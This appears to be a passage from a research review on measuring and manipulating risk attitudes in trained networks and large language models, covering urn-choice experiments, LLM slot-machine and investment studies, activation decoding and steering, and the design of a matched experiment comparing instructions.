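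Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, avoided that second problem by showing networks the exact contents of two urns before a single choice. Each urn held ten marbles, worth +1 if green, −1 if red and nothing if white. In the test, one urn held only white marbles and the other one of the 66 possible mixtures. The networks had nothing to learn because they could see the contents, and the offers matched exactly because every network faced every mixture.

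Grau-Moya and colleagues made outcomes during training worse or better than chance, without changing the learning rule. To make a network risk averse, the program sampled several possible outcomes and favoured those to which the network assigned the lowest values. By their formula, at a setting of −1, an urn with five green and five red marbles would produce a green one only about 12% of the time. Networks trained this way chose the safe urn most of the time, and networks trained at higher settings took more risks.

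A network that always seeks the highest average reward should avoid a mixed urn if mixed urns have usually paid badly. It would then choose like a risk-averse player, but training may have changed its estimate of the odds rather than its attitude to risk. Training an extra output to predict the next marble could test this. A network that has learned to expect bad draws would predict red marbles too often. Delétang and colleagues' method keeps the payouts fair and changes only the weighting of errors, so the predictions should stay accurate.

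Neither study compared the activity of individual units, and such a comparison would mean little between separately trained networks. Swapping two units in a network, along with all their connections, does not change its behaviour, so unit 12 in one network has no special relation to unit 12 in another. Two networks may also spread the same information over different numbers of units. If there is only one network per risk setting, any difference between them could come from their random starting weights.

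It would be better to train one network whose risk attitude changes with context. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest studying context-dependent attitudes in future work. During training, a cue could indicate whether each episode uses a low or a high risk setting. The experimenter could then measure how the same units respond to the same urns under both settings. Each setting should have at least two cues, so that units that track risk attitude can be distinguished from units that respond to a particular cue.

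### Language models at a slot machine

A large language model's behaviour changes with the prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played a slot machine that returned three times the bet 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10% of each bet. The models started with $100 and played until they stopped or went bankrupt. The prompt could include any combination of five additions: instructions to set their own target, maximise their final balance, or look for hidden patterns, and information about the size of a win or the odds of winning. The models either bet a fixed $10 each time or chose bets between $5 and $100.

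Bankruptcy rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 3% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with variable bets. Because variable bets can be larger, Lee and colleagues also matched the maximum bet for three models. With fixed bets, the models had to stake the maximum every round, yet on average they went bankrupt less often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum. In a follow-up with one model, bankruptcy rose sharply only when the model could choose a new bet after each loss. This shows that the freedom to revise bets matters, but the games still differed in length, balances and losses, so they are unsuitable for comparing activation between the two betting conditions.

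A second task gets closer to risk attitude. The models could leave with their money or choose among three gambles, and the most and least variable gambles had the same average loss. The models chose the most variable gamble in 26% to 32% of cases without the instruction to set a target, and in 38% to 42% with it. The options were the same, but a target makes a large win more useful, as in the human task with points targets. The models also raised their targets in about half of the games with this instruction, so the experimenter can't easily calculate what each gamble was worth.

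Lee and colleagues examined the internal activity of two small models, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, at the moment of each bet. They tried to decode three measures from this activity: betting aggression (the bet as a share of the balance), loss chasing (how much that share grows after a loss) and extreme betting (staking at least half the balance). Even if the bet stays at $10, a $10 loss raises the share from 10% of $100 to 11% of $90. To account for such effects, Lee and colleagues predicted each measure from the balance and round number, and decoded only the difference between the actual and predicted values. They tested the decoder only on games left out of its training.

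The table shows the fraction of the remaining variance that activity at one layer explained in each task. The mystery wheel was a roulette-like game with unknown odds.

| | Slot machine | Investment choice | Mystery wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, betting aggression | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, loss chasing | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gemma, extreme betting | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA, betting aggression | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
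| LLaMA, loss chasing | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA, extreme betting | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The easiest behaviour to decode was generally betting aggression in the slot machine and investment tasks, and loss chasing in the mystery wheel task. A decoder trained on one task failed on the others. These results are evidence against a single, easily readable signal for risk attitude in these models, but they are not conclusive. Loss chasing varied little in the investment task, and a decoder can't explain a behaviour that hardly varies.

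Removing the effects of balance and round number is also a much weaker control than matching trials. Two bets at the same balance in the same round can still differ in whether they follow a win or a loss, in the length of the losing streak before them, and in the wording of the prompt. Any of these differences could affect both the activity and the bet.

The goal-setting prompt made Gemma's betting aggression easier to decode in the slot machine task, raising the share of variance explained from 0.063 to 0.153. Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes the internal signal clearer. But the same increase would occur if the decodable part of betting had 2.7 times the variance, even if the noise and the relationship between the signal and betting stayed the same. To rule this out, they would need to compare the slopes too.

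Activity that predicts a bet doesn't necessarily influence it. Lee and colleagues found that pushing the models' internal state along the direction their decoder relied on didn't change the bets, but pushing it along a direction calculated from bold and cautious bets did. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) similarly shifted Gemma's choices on four fixed gambles by adding a pattern to its activity.

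### Does a language model have a stable risk attitude?

Looking for a prompt that changes a language model's risk attitude would make little sense if that attitude varied from task to task under the same prompt. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: flying a drone in wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a choice, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers then estimated how aggressive the choices were at each level of rated danger.

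Five of the six models had the same order from cautious to aggressive in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report p = 0.017 without Grok 4, using an approximation that is very conservative with so few models. If the orders were random, there would be a 1 in 14,400 chance of five models having the same order in all three tasks. Excluding a model because of its results usually weakens a finding, but allowing for the choice of which of the six to drop raises this chance to at most about 1 in 2,400.

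A consistent order among models could come from differences in how they rate danger rather than in their risk attitude. Suppose two models always make the same choices, but one rates a moderate danger at 60 and the other at 40. When compared at the same rating, the model that gives higher ratings will look bolder. A tendency to give high ratings could easily carry over from drones to patients to investments, which would produce the same order.

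The models were less consistent in how strongly their choices depended on the rated danger, and their order on this measure changed from task to task. This sensitivity plays a similar role to the inverse temperature, β, so an experimenter who moves a language model to a new context should expect something like β to change even if the model's general caution stays the same.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the gambles

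In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played slot machines in the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person. Every session in the poor and middle-income roles lasted longer than any session in the rich role. But the poor character started with $50 and had to survive, so the role, the money and the goal changed together. The model may also only be reproducing how texts describe poor gamblers, and a similar doubt applies to people who imagined someone else's advice.

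*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the human experiments on identical gambles. It asked models in different roles to compare one gamble with a list of sure amounts, and fitted risk and loss-aversion parameters to the answers. The role's gender and age didn't appear to affect these parameters. Changing them would therefore probably be a poor way to manipulate risk attitude, but it could serve as a control. If two roles differ in wording but produce the same fitted parameters, any difference in activations between them shows how much wording alone can change activations.

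A model fitted to a learner's choices should include decisiveness as well as risk attitude. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave the same pairs of gambles to language models and 360 people, and used a choice model with separate parameters for risk preference, loss aversion, probability weighting and decisiveness. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted its parameters separately for each way of framing the choices.

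The gambles also need to vary enough to identify these parameters. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people raised their bets as the odds improved, while language models adjusted theirs less. Claude consistently bet more than 60% of what it had. A model that bets a similar share whatever the odds may be risk seeking, or it may tend to produce certain numbers. Choices between two described options avoid this problem. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) took a fixed list of gambles from an existing data set. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) generated its own, which gives the experimenter full control over amounts and probabilities.

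A well-matched experiment could combine these methods. The experimenter would write several versions each of the trader instruction, a neutral instruction and an equally demanding control, all about the same length. She would show each gamble in a new conversation, so that no earlier outcome could affect the answer, and read the model's probability of accepting it directly from the output. She would record activity at the last word of the gamble, where the most recent text is identical in every condition.

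The instruction would still be part of the input, so activity at that word could differ just because the earlier words did. She should therefore look for the difference between trader and neutral instructions in one set of wordings and test it in a held-out set. If the pattern also follows λ in the new wordings and doesn't appear with the demanding control, it is much less likely to be explained by the particular words or the work of following an instruction.
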